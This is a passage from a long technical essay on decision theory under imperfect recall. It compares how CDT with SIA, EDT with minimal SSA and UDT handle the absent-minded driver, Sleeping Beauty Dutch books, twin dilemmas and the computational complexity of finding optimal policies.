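This sum counts the second junction twice. The first term includes what he will do there if he is now at the first junction, and the second term counts the same choice again for the case in which he is there now. EDT makes a similar error when combined with SIA. But Piccione and Rubinstein's driver assumes that his new probability applies only now and in the future, and he infers nothing from it about what he did earlier, so his credence that he is at the first junction stays at 3/5 while he compares options. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about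 1.185 when calculated before the drive.

If a driver who reasons like this adopts minimal SSA, his credence that he is at the first junction rises to 2/3, and he then wants to continue with probability 5/12 rather than 2/3. To continue with probability 2/3, he must also treat his choice as evidence about what he did at an earlier junction, as EDT with minimal SSA requires.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, although the driver faces different considerations when he plans and when he acts. At one junction he can decide only what to do there. He knows that the same reasoning will persuade him at the other junction, but he can't use that fact to control his choice there. Because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets off. Under this reasoning, which is CDT with SIA, he has no reason to abandon the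 plan if he takes his other choice as fixed at 2/3.

Several other participants reached the same policy. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli 1997) also has the agent take the acts of its "twin selves" as given, and proves that every optimal policy passes a consistency test built on that assumption. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom might act first. The optimal policy is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, but there is another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no policy for a single absent-minded driver can achieve.

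Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to accept the assumptions of Aumann, Hart and Perry as the only reading of the problem. In reply to the charge that controlling a junction where one isn't would take wizardry, they asked what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that a change of mind now is a single event and no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. An EDT agent would find this a fair question. But an agent that accepts the evidence has to stop weighting histories by their number of junctions, or it counts the connection between its choices twice.

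They also offered a variant in which the driver can control the later junction. At each junction, he runs a program that computes his rational probability of continuing. He can type Y to accept its output, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability p\* from then on. They say that, intuitively, a rational driver should type Y whatever p\* is. But if the output is 2/3 and p\* is 1/3, he expects 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y. Holding his other choice fixed doesn't help here, because the replacement program would automatically govern the next junction.

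However, the new option changes the original decision problem, and with it the best plan. If the driver types N with probability q whenever the program asks, his ex ante utility is

q · 1 + (1 − q) · 2/3 · [3q + 2(1 − q)] = 4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3

This reaches its maximum of 1.375 at q = 1/4. So in the bar he would have planned to type N a quarter of the time, because that gives him some chance of following different rules at the two junctions. The intuition that he should always type Y is wrong, and CDT with SIA permits the better plan.

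### What the betting arguments prove

Philosophers reached the same pairings by asking which Beauties a bookmaker could exploit. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) gives one against halfers who follow CDT. The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday, before the toss, and another at every waking. The first row of the table below shows how such a book works, and the second shows a similar book against thirders who follow EDT, both with illustrative amounts.

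| Target | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each waking | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT+SSA | Lose $15 on heads, win $16 on tails | Win $11 on heads, lose $10 on tails | −15 + 11 = −$4 | 16 − 20 = −$4 |
| EDT+SIA | Win $16 on heads, lose $15 on tails | Lose $20 on heads, win $5.50 on tails | 16 − 20 = −$4 | −15 + 11 = −$4 |

On Sunday, everyone gives heads a probability of ½, so either Sunday bet has an expected gain of 50 cents. When Beauty wakes, if she follows CDT with minimal SSA, she expects to gain ½ × $11 − ½ × $10, or 50 cents, from the first waking bet and accepts it. If she follows EDT with SIA, she expects to gain ⅔ × $11 − ⅓ × $20, or about 67 cents, from the second and accepts it. In both books, she expects to lose $3 from the waking bet under CDT with SIA and $4.50 under EDT with minimal SSA, so she declines it in either case.

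Halfers who follow EDT still need the right version of halfing. Draper and Pust (2008) constructed a Dutch book in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. Suppose that on Sunday she accepts a bet that loses $12 on heads and wins $13 on tails. (These amounts are again illustrative.) If she raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when told it is Monday, she will also accept a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and she is then certain to lose $2. EDT can't protect her, because there is only one Monday and so no matching bet at another awakening to take into account. Under minimal SSA her credence stays at 1/2 and she refuses the Monday bet.

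Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) generalises the thirder and halfer rules and argues that the choice between them depends on one's decision theory. Dutch books favour the thirder rule for CDT agents and the halfer rule for EDT agents (Conitzer notes that Briggs gives a Dutch book against an EDT thirder). Scoring rules, which grade beliefs by their accuracy, support the same division.

Briggs also argues independently for the thirder rule, on the grounds that irrelevant details can change the credence that the halfer rule gives. Suppose the experimenters show Beauty a red slip of paper on one day and a blue slip on the other, in random order. If the coin lands heads, she has an even chance of seeing red, while if it lands tails, she is sure to see it on one of the two days. Minimal SSA therefore puts her credence in heads at 1/3 when she sees red, instead of 1/2.

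The objection matters if Beauty wants her credences to describe the world, but the change doesn't affect her bets in Oesterheld's version of EDT. Red occurs at most once per run, so her choice now covers one waking on tails instead of two. She values backing heads at L/3 and backing tails at 2R/3, so she still backs heads only if L exceeds 2R. This assumes that her choice on red is no evidence about her choice on blue. Conitzer (2015) drops that assumption in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*.

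Conitzer proves that a CDT thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payoff in what the paper on rational choice calls *additive games*. In these games, the coin alone determines how often Beauty wakes and what she observes each time, and the effect of each act on the total payoff doesn't depend on her other acts. A CDT halfer sometimes fails to maximise her ex ante expected payoff in these games, as the bet with L = 3 and R = 2 shows.

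The proof splits the total payoff into contributions from each waking. Before the toss, a waking's contribution counts in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder who can't tell several wakings apart gives them credences in the same proportions, so the act that looks best to her when she wakes also adds the most to her total payoff.

So no one can make a Dutch book against a thirder who follows CDT if she knows the bets in advance, her bets don't affect her later wakings or the other bets, and she gets the same offer whenever she has the same information. Hitchcock, Draper and Pust, and Briggs had already discussed her immunity to such books. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* notes that Joseph Halpern (2006) found a Dutch book against thirders too, but any such book against a thirder who follows CDT must violate at least one of these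 conditions.

Conitzer's conclusion is stronger than Taylor's because it states what a CDT thirder will do, not just what she may do. But it covers far fewer problems. For example, the absent-minded driver problem is not an additive game, because exiting at the first junction prevents the driver from reaching the second.

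## Why does CDT with SIA also permit policies that UDT rejects?

Sometimes an agent can gain only by changing several of its choices together. This never happens in Conitzer's additive games, but in other problems the value of one choice can depend on another. A CDT agent considers changing only one act at a time. If an improvement requires two changes, each may look like a mistake on its own, and the agent then has no reason to leave a bad policy.

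In Abram Demski's summary of Taylor's theorem, the optimal UDT policies are a subset of those that CDT with SIA can follow, because UDT allows *self-coordination* and CDT with SIA does not. An agent coordinates with itself when it chooses the actions of all its instances together, instead of choosing for one while holding the others fixed. The instances may be copies of the agent or the same forgetful agent at different times.

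UDT is the more demanding theory because it permits only a subset of the policies that CDT with SIA permits. UDT requires a policy to do at least as well as every other policy, while CDT with SIA requires only that no change to a single act would do better.

### A driver who should never exit

Wei Dai thought that Demski's remark understated how implausible CDT with SIA is, and changed the absent-minded driver's payoffs to show why. The driver now gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his ex ante expected utility is

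U(p) = (1 − p) · 1 + p(1 − p) · 0 + p² · 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

The best policy is clearly always to continue, which is worth 2. But CDT with SIA ratifies three policies.

| Probability of continuing | Credence in first junction | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A driver who expects to exit at every junction is sure he is at the first one. If he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. Wei Dai asked whether this reasoning wasn't "just obviously crazy".

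Each step follows from the driver's assumptions. If a stranger were to take over at the second junction and were certain to exit there, the driver would be right to exit at the first. His mistake is to treat his own later choice as if a stranger were making it.

The middle policy, p = 1/4, is the worst one available because it minimizes U(p). CDT with SIA permits it because the slope, 4p − 1, is zero there, and checking only the slope doesn't distinguish a minimum from a maximum. However, the policy is unstable. If the driver thought he was slightly more likely to continue, he would prefer to continue for certain, and if he thought he was slightly less likely, he would prefer to exit.

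Always exiting is more stable, because small increases in p lower his expected utility. U(p) exceeds 1 only when p is greater than 1/2, so he can see that continuing is better only if he considers a large change at both junctions together.

An EDT agent with minimal SSA beliefs does consider such changes. The problem has only one observation, so this agent ranks every value of p by its ex ante utility and accepts only p = 1.

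The loss under CDT with SIA has no upper limit. If driving past both exits were worth a million instead of 2, a driver who expected to take the next exit would still get 0 by continuing once, so CDT with SIA would still permit him to exit immediately and get 1.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where the driver has no positive reason to exit either. There are three junctions, and he gets 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and 0 otherwise. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected utility is 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/9. If he expects to exit at every junction, continuing once still gets him 0. Exiting also gets him 0, so CDT with SIA permits him to exit every time.

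### Two observations that have to agree

EDT with minimal SSA also permits inferior policies when an agent has to coordinate its responses to different observations. In another of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent makes one observation and chooses A or B, then makes a second observation and chooses again without remembering its first choice. It gets 2 if it chose A both times, 1 if it chose B both times, and nothing otherwise.

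Let a and b be the probabilities of choosing A on the first and second observation. Then

U(a, b) = 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Choosing A twice is best, but an agent that expects to choose B twice has no reason to deviate. On the first observation, it expects to choose B later, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. On the second, it believes it chose B earlier, and the same comparison applies. Both theories also permit a third policy, choosing A with probability 1/3 each time, which has an expected utility of only 2/3.

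EDT does no better than CDT here because each observation occurs only once per run. An EDT agent has no other act to treat as linked to the current one, so it holds its choice on the other observation fixed, as a CDT agent does. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the two theories permit the same policies in every problem without absentmindedness. The loss can again be arbitrarily large, since both theories would permit choosing B twice even if choosing A twice were worth a million.

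The problem remains even if the agent remembers its first choice, so that "I chose A" and "I chose B" are different observations. The policy "choose B first, and choose B again whatever happened" is still worth only 1. Under this policy, the agent never observes "I chose A", so neither theory constrains what it would do after that observation. When it makes its first choice, it expects that it would follow A with B, for a payoff of 0, so it chooses B.

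An agent that remembered choosing A would want to choose A again. Game theorists handle such cases by requiring a policy to remain good when every action has a small chance of occurring by mistake. The agent would then sometimes choose A first, so this requirement would make it choose A again, which would make A the better first choice too. Lambert and colleagues adapt the requirement to agents with imperfect memory and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that satisfies it.

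But allowing for mistakes doesn't help the agent that forgets. If its other choice is B with probability 99%, choosing A is worth 0.02 and choosing B is worth 0.99. Wei Dai's driver also keeps exiting even with a small chance of continuing by mistake. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, citing a password game from a 1998 book by Rubinstein in which their approach keeps an equilibrium that one might call unrealistic.

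They also defend the assumption that a player controls only its immediate action, which they find especially suitable for an organisation whose members share a goal but can't coordinate or communicate. They say these equilibria may be less relevant where a player has more control over its later actions. Whether choosing B twice is irrational therefore depends partly on whether the agent can adopt a whole policy at once.

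### The proven ordering

These examples fit a general ordering. In every finite problem, EDT with minimal SSA permits all ex ante optimal policies, and CDT with SIA permits every policy that EDT with minimal SSA permits. Tewolde and colleagues state this as Lemma 17 of their 2023 paper and credit it to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

| Theory | What the agent compares its policy with |
|---|---|
| UDT | Every other policy |
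| EDT+SSA | Every policy that differs in its response to one observation |
| CDT+SIA | A change to one act, with all its other acts fixed |

The first inclusion is immediate. If no other policy is better, then no policy that differs on just one observation is better.

For the second, suppose a policy passes the EDT test, meaning that its probabilities on each observation maximise ex ante utility when the rest of the policy is held fixed. The first-order conditions then hold on each observation, so no small shift of probability there raises ex ante utility to first order. The conditions for the whole policy are just the conditions for each observation taken together, so the policy satisfies them and CDT with SIA permits it.

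Neither inclusion works in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues show this in a single problem with two observations. On the first observation, the agent can take L, C or R, and on the second, X or Y. Taking L at the start brings the first observation up again. The agent gets 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for taking R at the start and then Y. Everything else pays nothing. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of the corresponding actions, its ex ante utility is

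U = 5 · l · r · x + r · y

| Response to first observation | Response to second | Ex ante utility | CDT+SIA | EDT+SSA | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | X | 0 | permits | rejects | rejects |
| R | Y | 1 | permits | permits | rejects |
| L or R, with probability 1/2 each | X | 5/4 | permits | permits | permits |

In the first row, the agent gets 5 only if it takes L on one occasion and R on the next. Departing from C only once never achieves this, so a CDT agent finds no better option than C. An EDT agent can suppose that it tosses a coin between L and R whenever it makes the first observation, which gives it a one in four chance of taking L and then R. The expected payoff is 5/4, so the EDT agent abandons C.

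The EDT agent has to consider randomised actions to see the improvement, because it would still get nothing if it always took L or always took R. For CDT, checking the unrandomised actions is enough, because the value of a lottery under CDT is the average of the values of its possible results.

To move from the second row to the third, the agent would have to start mixing L with R after the first observation and also switch from Y to X after the second. However, always taking R is its best response to the first observation if it expects to choose Y, and Y is its best response to the second if it expects to take R.

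### Demski's correction and the two versions of UDT

Demski initially made a stronger claim. In a 2019 post, he treated three approaches as equivalent: CDT with SIA, EDT with minimal SSA, and UDT1.0, which chooses one output at a time. He thought that only UDT1.1, which chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, added coordination.

Wei Dai replied that UDT1.0 already solves the driver's problem correctly. The driver receives the same input at both junctions, so his algorithm evaluates "continue" as continuing at both, which is worth 2, compared with 1 for "exit".

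Oesterheld worked through the driver's problem for Wei Dai under EDT with minimal SSA. Wei Dai then proposed ranking the theories by their power to coordinate an agent's instances, with UDT1.0 first, EDT with minimal SSA second, and CDT with SIA last. EDT with minimal SSA can coordinate instances only if they make the same observation, and CDT with SIA can't coordinate even those. He thought UDT1.0 could "probably" coordinate instances with different observations, though some cases seemed to require UDT1.1. Demski agreed and marked the equation in his post as incorrect. He has since said that he no longer endorses the direction the post advocates, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

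Wei Dai introduced UDT1.1 in 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, to handle a problem in which Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. They win a prize only if they choose differently.

When a UDT1.0 agent receives the input "1", the result of returning A depends on what the same algorithm returns on input "2". Neither number gives the agent a reason to favour A or B, so it may well reason the same way on both inputs and return the same letter, in which case it wins nothing. This problem appeared to be a counterexample to Wei Dai's earlier assumption that the logical connections between an agent's instances would lead it to the best overall policy even if it considered one output at a time.

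A UDT1.1 agent sets its input aside at first and compares all four possible mappings:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | nothing |
| A | B | prize |
| B | A | prize |
| B | B | nothing |

A UDT agent chooses one of two mappings tied for best before it looks up its own number. The copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same code on the same calculation. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers the chosen mapping never has to repeat the calculation.

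One contributor to the discussion disputed that UDT1.0 needed fixing. They argued that someone could build a UDT1.0 agent whose mathematical intuition (the module that predicts the consequences of each output) already connects "A on input 1" with "B on input 2", and that this agent would win. Another objected that this builds the solution into the agent without explaining how the agent found it. The first contributor is right that a winning UDT1.0 agent can exist, but the argument leaves the coordination problem to whoever designs the module.

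Wei Dai's ranking is uncertain for the same reason. On LessWrong, UDT1.0 is derived from EDT by dropping the observation from the beliefs the agent conditions on. This determines how the agent treats instances that receive the same input, but not what one output implies about the outputs on other inputs, which the verdicts depend on.

| What the agent assumes about its output on the other input | Choosing A twice pays 2, B twice pays 1 | Two copies must choose differently |
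|---|---|---|
| It stays as expected | Permits A twice, B twice, or A with probability 1/3 each time | Permits either winning mapping, or tossing a coin on each input |
| It matches the output under consideration | Chooses A twice | Both copies choose alike and win nothing |

Under the first assumption, UDT1.0 permits exactly the same policies as EDT with minimal SSA, by Oesterheld's equation. Under the second, UDT1.0 does better in one problem and worse in the other. CDT would reject both copies choosing A, because either copy could win by switching. The worst policy CDT permits there is tossing a coin, which wins half the time.

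A proof-based version of UDT1.0 can also fail where CDT succeeds. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies of an agent which of two buttons to press. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does, so CDT with SIA permits only obedience. But the proof-based UDT1.0 agent looks for a proof that if every instance told to press button 1 does so, the payoff will be a particular amount. It can't easily find one, because the payoff also depends on the other copy, which may have received a different instruction. UDT1.1 avoids this problem by evaluating "always obey" as one policy.

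UDT1.0 therefore has no fixed place in the ordering unless someone specifies how its outputs on different inputs are connected. The proven ordering applies to ex ante optimal policies, which UDT1.1 selects.

### What coordination costs

Finding the best policy, and not just one that passes the CDT test, can take a lot of computation.

Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show why with a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies all of them. The corresponding decision problem starts with a randomly chosen clause. The agent answers "true" or "false" for each of the clause's three variables in turn, seeing only the current variable's name. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.

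The agent can't tell which clause was picked at random, so it must give the same answer for a variable in every clause. Its expected utility can reach 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. An efficient method for finding the best policy would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently, and so every other problem in NP.

In this problem, CDT with SIA permits a deterministic policy if no change to a single variable's answer would increase the number of satisfied clauses. Many assignments can meet this condition without satisfying as many clauses as possible. No variable comes up twice in a run, so EDT with minimal SSA permits the same policies as CDT with SIA.

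How hard it is to find a policy also depends on how much error is acceptable. The table gives the known results for one agent, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. For UDT, the task is to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. For EDT and CDT, it is to find a policy that the agent could gain almost nothing by deviating from.

| Theory | Very small error allowed | Moderate error allowed |
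|---|---|---|
| UDT | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT+SSA, with a fixed limit on actions per observation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| CDT+SIA | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

"Very small" means the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the description of the problem grows, while "moderate" means it shrinks only polynomially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. PLS covers problems solvable by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring solution until there isn't one, which may take a very long time. CLS, or continuous local search, is the analogous class for smoothly adjustable quantities, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller than PLS.

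The CDT result holds because CDT with SIA matches the first-order conditions, so an agent can search by gradient ascent. For EDT with minimal SSA, Tewolde and colleagues have the agent repeatedly replace its response to one observation with a nearly best response. Finding that response can be hard if the number of actions has no fixed limit. In a problem with a single observation, EDT with minimal SSA permits only optimal policies, so finding a policy it permits is as hard as finding an optimal one.

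The CDT result also depends on how one measures an error made after a rare observation. In the problem where the agent remembers its first choice, suppose it chooses A first with probability 1 − ε and always chooses A second. After a first choice of B, choosing A earns it 1 less than choosing B again. Measured before the first choice, the expected loss is only ε. The 2023 paper measured errors after the observation, and could place the problem in CLS only where it had a lower bound on how often each reachable observation occurs. The 2024 paper measures them in advance, so it doesn't need this bound.

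Finding the best policy is still NP-hard when an agent considers only the policies that CDT permits, because the ex ante optimal policy is always one of them.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make CDT-based reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. CDT's policies are easier to find because they have to pass a weaker test than UDT's, but the policy an agent finds may be much worse than the best one.

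### Problems with several players

A permissive test has another advantage once other players are involved, as Lambert and colleagues show with a driver fleeing from a policeman. There are two exits, which the driver again can't tell apart, and a camera at the second ensures that she is caught if she leaves there. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the highway. The driver gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if she doesn't. If she continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

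p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For any fixed q, this curve bends upwards, so the driver's best policy is either to continue every time or to exit every time. But the policeman would respond to either policy by waiting in the right place, and she would then want to switch. So no pair of policies is stable if the driver can revise her whole policy.

If she can revise only one act at a time, there is an equilibrium at p ≈ 0.618 and q ≈ 0.447, where she escapes about 38% of the time. This is her worst policy against that policeman. She would escape about 55% of the time if she always left at the first exit. The weaker test guarantees a solution here only because it allows a policy that minimizes her chance of escape.

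Equilibria based on EDT can also fail to exist when there are several players. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, deciding whether one exists is harder than solving an NP-complete problem. Tewolde and colleagues find that equilibria based on CDT are about as hard to compute as Nash equilibria in ordinary games, where players remember everything.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some forgetful agents can find the best policy efficiently. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies new classes of one-player and two-player games that can be solved in polynomial time. None of these games involve absentmindedness. The method transforms a game into one with *A-loss recall*, in which every memory lapse comes from a player forgetting its own actions.

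The agent that must choose A twice or B twice has this kind of memory. A planner can solve the problem as if the agent remembered its first choice, and will find that A followed by A is best. The agent doesn't need to remember that choice, because it can infer from its deterministic policy that it chose A. In the 3SAT problem, by contrast, the agent also forgets which variables it has already been asked about, and it can't infer these from its policy.

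For problems in general, Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 benchmark applies *regret matching*, a family of algorithms that researchers had previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker. For each action, the basic version keeps a running total of how far that action's slope exceeds the average slope under the current policy. It then sets the probabilities of the actions in proportion to their positive totals. Unlike gradient descent, it doesn't require choosing a step size. The regret-matching methods were consistently faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good and often better.

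These methods can still settle on a bad policy. In Wei Dai's driver problem, if the basic version starts at p = 1/2, the slope for continuing is 2 and the slope for exiting is 1, so it moves to always continuing. If it starts at p = 0.2, the slopes are 0.8 and 1, and it moves to always exiting and stays there.

Starting with equal probabilities doesn't guarantee the best policy either. Suppose there are three junctions, and the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first, 0 for leaving at the second or third, and 1.2 for driving past all three. At p = 1/2, the slope for continuing is 0.9 and the slope for exiting is 1. The algorithm therefore converges to always exiting, which yields 1, although always continuing would yield 1.2.

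## Does the result hold when the predictor does not run copies of the agent?

Taylor's theorem applies to a predictor that runs a copy of the agent, because the copy's choice then counts as another act by the same agent. But a predictor might instead be a twin who thinks along similar but not identical lines, or an interviewer who relies on a few revealing answers. Cooper and colleagues find that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, some set of self-locating beliefs still leads CDT to permit the ex ante optimal policy. They also prove that in some other problems, no reasonable beliefs lead CDT to permit it.

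### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues use the word *dependant* for anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. Each dependant has a *dependence function* F, which gives the dependant's policy for every policy the agent might have. If the agent has two possible acts and takes the first with probability p, the dependant takes its version of that act with probability F(p). An exact copy has F(p) = p. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. F can be the same whether the connection comes from simulation, shared genes or a questionnaire.

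The rest of the setting resembles Taylor's environments, except that in each state one dependant acts, choosing at random according to its own policy. The agent's physical choice also counts as a dependant, normally with F(p) = p. For simplicity the agent has only one observation, but the results carry over to several if it considers its response to each one separately.

### A twin who decides twice

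Their main example is a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must either cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to make the choice. If she defects even once, Dorothea is incriminated. Dorothea's utilities are as follows:

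| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. Whatever Dorothea does, she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. Her ex ante expected utility is therefore

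U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

A CDT agent who is sure that she is Dorothea defects. But Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her at each waking, then copying the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora therefore cooperates with probability exactly F(p). In this model, Dorothea could be any one of six simulations or her real self, so SIA gives her a credence of 6/7 in being simulated.

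If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, so the expected gain is

3 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) = 4p(1 − p)F(p)

If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

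6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

Multiplying by 7, the number of places where Dorothea might be, gives 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, the slope of U(p). So the identity behind Taylor's theorem holds here, even though Theodora isn't a copy of Dorothea.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Theodora's, at each waking | Ex ante utility | CDT with these beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | permits |
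| about 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest) | permits |
| about 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 (the highest) | permits |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | rejects |

Always cooperating is worth exactly as much as always defecting, but CDT permits only always defecting. When the simulations all cooperate or all defect, no single one can change the majority, so Dorothea sees only what she would lose by cooperating. As with Wei Dai's driver, the worst policy of all also passes the test.

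As in Newcomb's problem, the simulated Dorothea has to care about what happens to the real one.

### When a finite number of copies is enough

Suppose a dependant looks at N sampled acts and responds by some rule. The probability of each possible sample is the product of the agent's probabilities for the acts in it. The dependence function F adds up these products, each multiplied by the probability that the rule assigns to the response given that sample. The rule's probabilities can't be negative, so F can be written as a polynomial without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, so a finite number of simulations can reproduce all functions of this kind and no others.

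Theodora's function seems to fail because of the term −(4/3)p³. But if one also uses 1 − p, the probability of defecting, as a variable, the same function becomes

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

The four terms correspond to three, two, one and no cooperating simulations.

Simulations cannot reproduce some polynomials. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. It then always cooperates when p = 1/2 and always defects when p = 0. If it runs N simulations, it must defect whenever all N defect, because that is the only sample it sees when p = 0. But at p = 1/2 all N defect with probability (1/2)^N, so the dependant would sometimes defect when it should always cooperate. Simulations can reproduce any polynomial dependence function if the dependant takes every act with positive probability under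 every policy.

A different number of simulations would also work. Theodora could run a fourth at each waking and ignore it, which would raise Dorothea's credence in being simulated from 6/7 to 8/9. Dorothea's average influence as a simulation would fall by enough to offset this, so CDT would permit the same policies.

### Approximating other kinds of dependence

In the second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking is now √(0.8p + 0.1), so she cooperates both times with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's ex ante utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is to always cooperate.

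A square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations reproduces this function. Cooper and colleagues offer two ways round the difficulty. In the first, Theodora runs N simulations at each waking, treats the proportion that cooperate as if it were p, and applies the square-root formula to it. As N grows, this model comes as close as one likes to the true function. Each simulation has less influence, but there are more of them. The causal advantage of cooperating is approximately

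2N/(2N + 1) × 3 × 0.4/N − 1/(2N + 1) × 1.6 = 0.8/(2N + 1)

so for large enough N, CDT permits only cooperation.

With this method, the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original for any continuous dependence function. But the method doesn't pick out a definite set of permitted policies. An approximation can stay close to the true function while wiggling around it, and each turning point may add a policy that CDT permits. With suitably chosen wiggles, many bad policies also become limits of permitted ones. Cooper and colleagues point out that, unlike these bad policies, the ex ante optimum is a limit of permitted policies under every sequence of suitable approximations.

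Their second method fits the simulations only to the policy that Dorothea expects to follow and to small departures from it. This is possible exactly when the dependence function is differentiable (has a well-defined slope) at that policy. If she expects always to cooperate, one simulation per waking is enough, provided that Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 when the simulation cooperates and 0.527 when it defects. These numbers match the true function's value and slope at p = 1. Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/3, and cooperating gains her 1.2 if she is simulated and loses her 1.6 if she isn't, an average gain of 4/15.

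The model would give the wrong answer for a policy far from p = 1. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because a CDT agent considers only what one different act would cause, given the policy it expects to follow. The agent has to treat the choice of simulation model as varying with its policy but not caused by it.

### Generalised generalised thirding

The simulations can now be left out. Cooper and colleagues define a belief rule called *generalised generalised thirding* (GGT), so named because SIA is also known as generalised thirding. SIA weights each state only by its visit frequency, and GGT multiplies that frequency by a weight ρ, which measures how strongly the dependant who acts in that state responds to the agent's policy.

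The agent also needs to know what its act would amount to if it were the dependant. With two acts, let τ(C) be the probability that the dependant cooperates if the agent "in its place" cooperates, and τ(D) the probability if the agent defects. If F′(p) is the slope of the dependence function, then

τ(C) = F(p) + (1 − p)F′(p)/ρ

τ(D) = F(p) − pF′(p)/ρ

The weight ρ can be any number large enough to keep both τ(C) and τ(D) between 0 and 1. The difference τ(C) − τ(D) is F′(p)/ρ, so a steeper response requires a larger weight or more influence per act. If the dependant reliably does the opposite of what the agent does, F(p) = 1 − p. A weight of 1 then gives τ(C) = 0 and τ(D) = 1, and the agent reasons as though its act might come out reversed. If the dependant doesn't respond to small changes in p, the agent may give it no weight.

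The rule works much like SIA in Taylor's proof. If the agent raises p by a small amount ε, each dependant's probability of cooperating changes by ε × ρ × (τ(C) − τ(D)). With visit frequencies weighted by ρ, the slope of U therefore equals the causal advantage of cooperating times the total weight.

In the second version of the example, a weight of 0.8 works for the drugged Dorothea and a weight of 2 for Theodora. There are two wakings, so the total weight is 0.8 + 2 × 2 = 4.8, and Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. By cooperating, she loses 2 if she is Dorothea and gains 0.6 if she is Theodora, so her average gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

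| Model, if Dorothea expects always to cooperate | Credence in being herself | Causal gain from cooperating | Total weight | Gain × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N simulations per waking | 1/(2N + 1) | about 0.8/(2N + 1) | 2N + 1 | about 0.8 |
| One simulation per waking, fitted at p = 1 | 1/3 | 4/15 | 3 | 0.8 |
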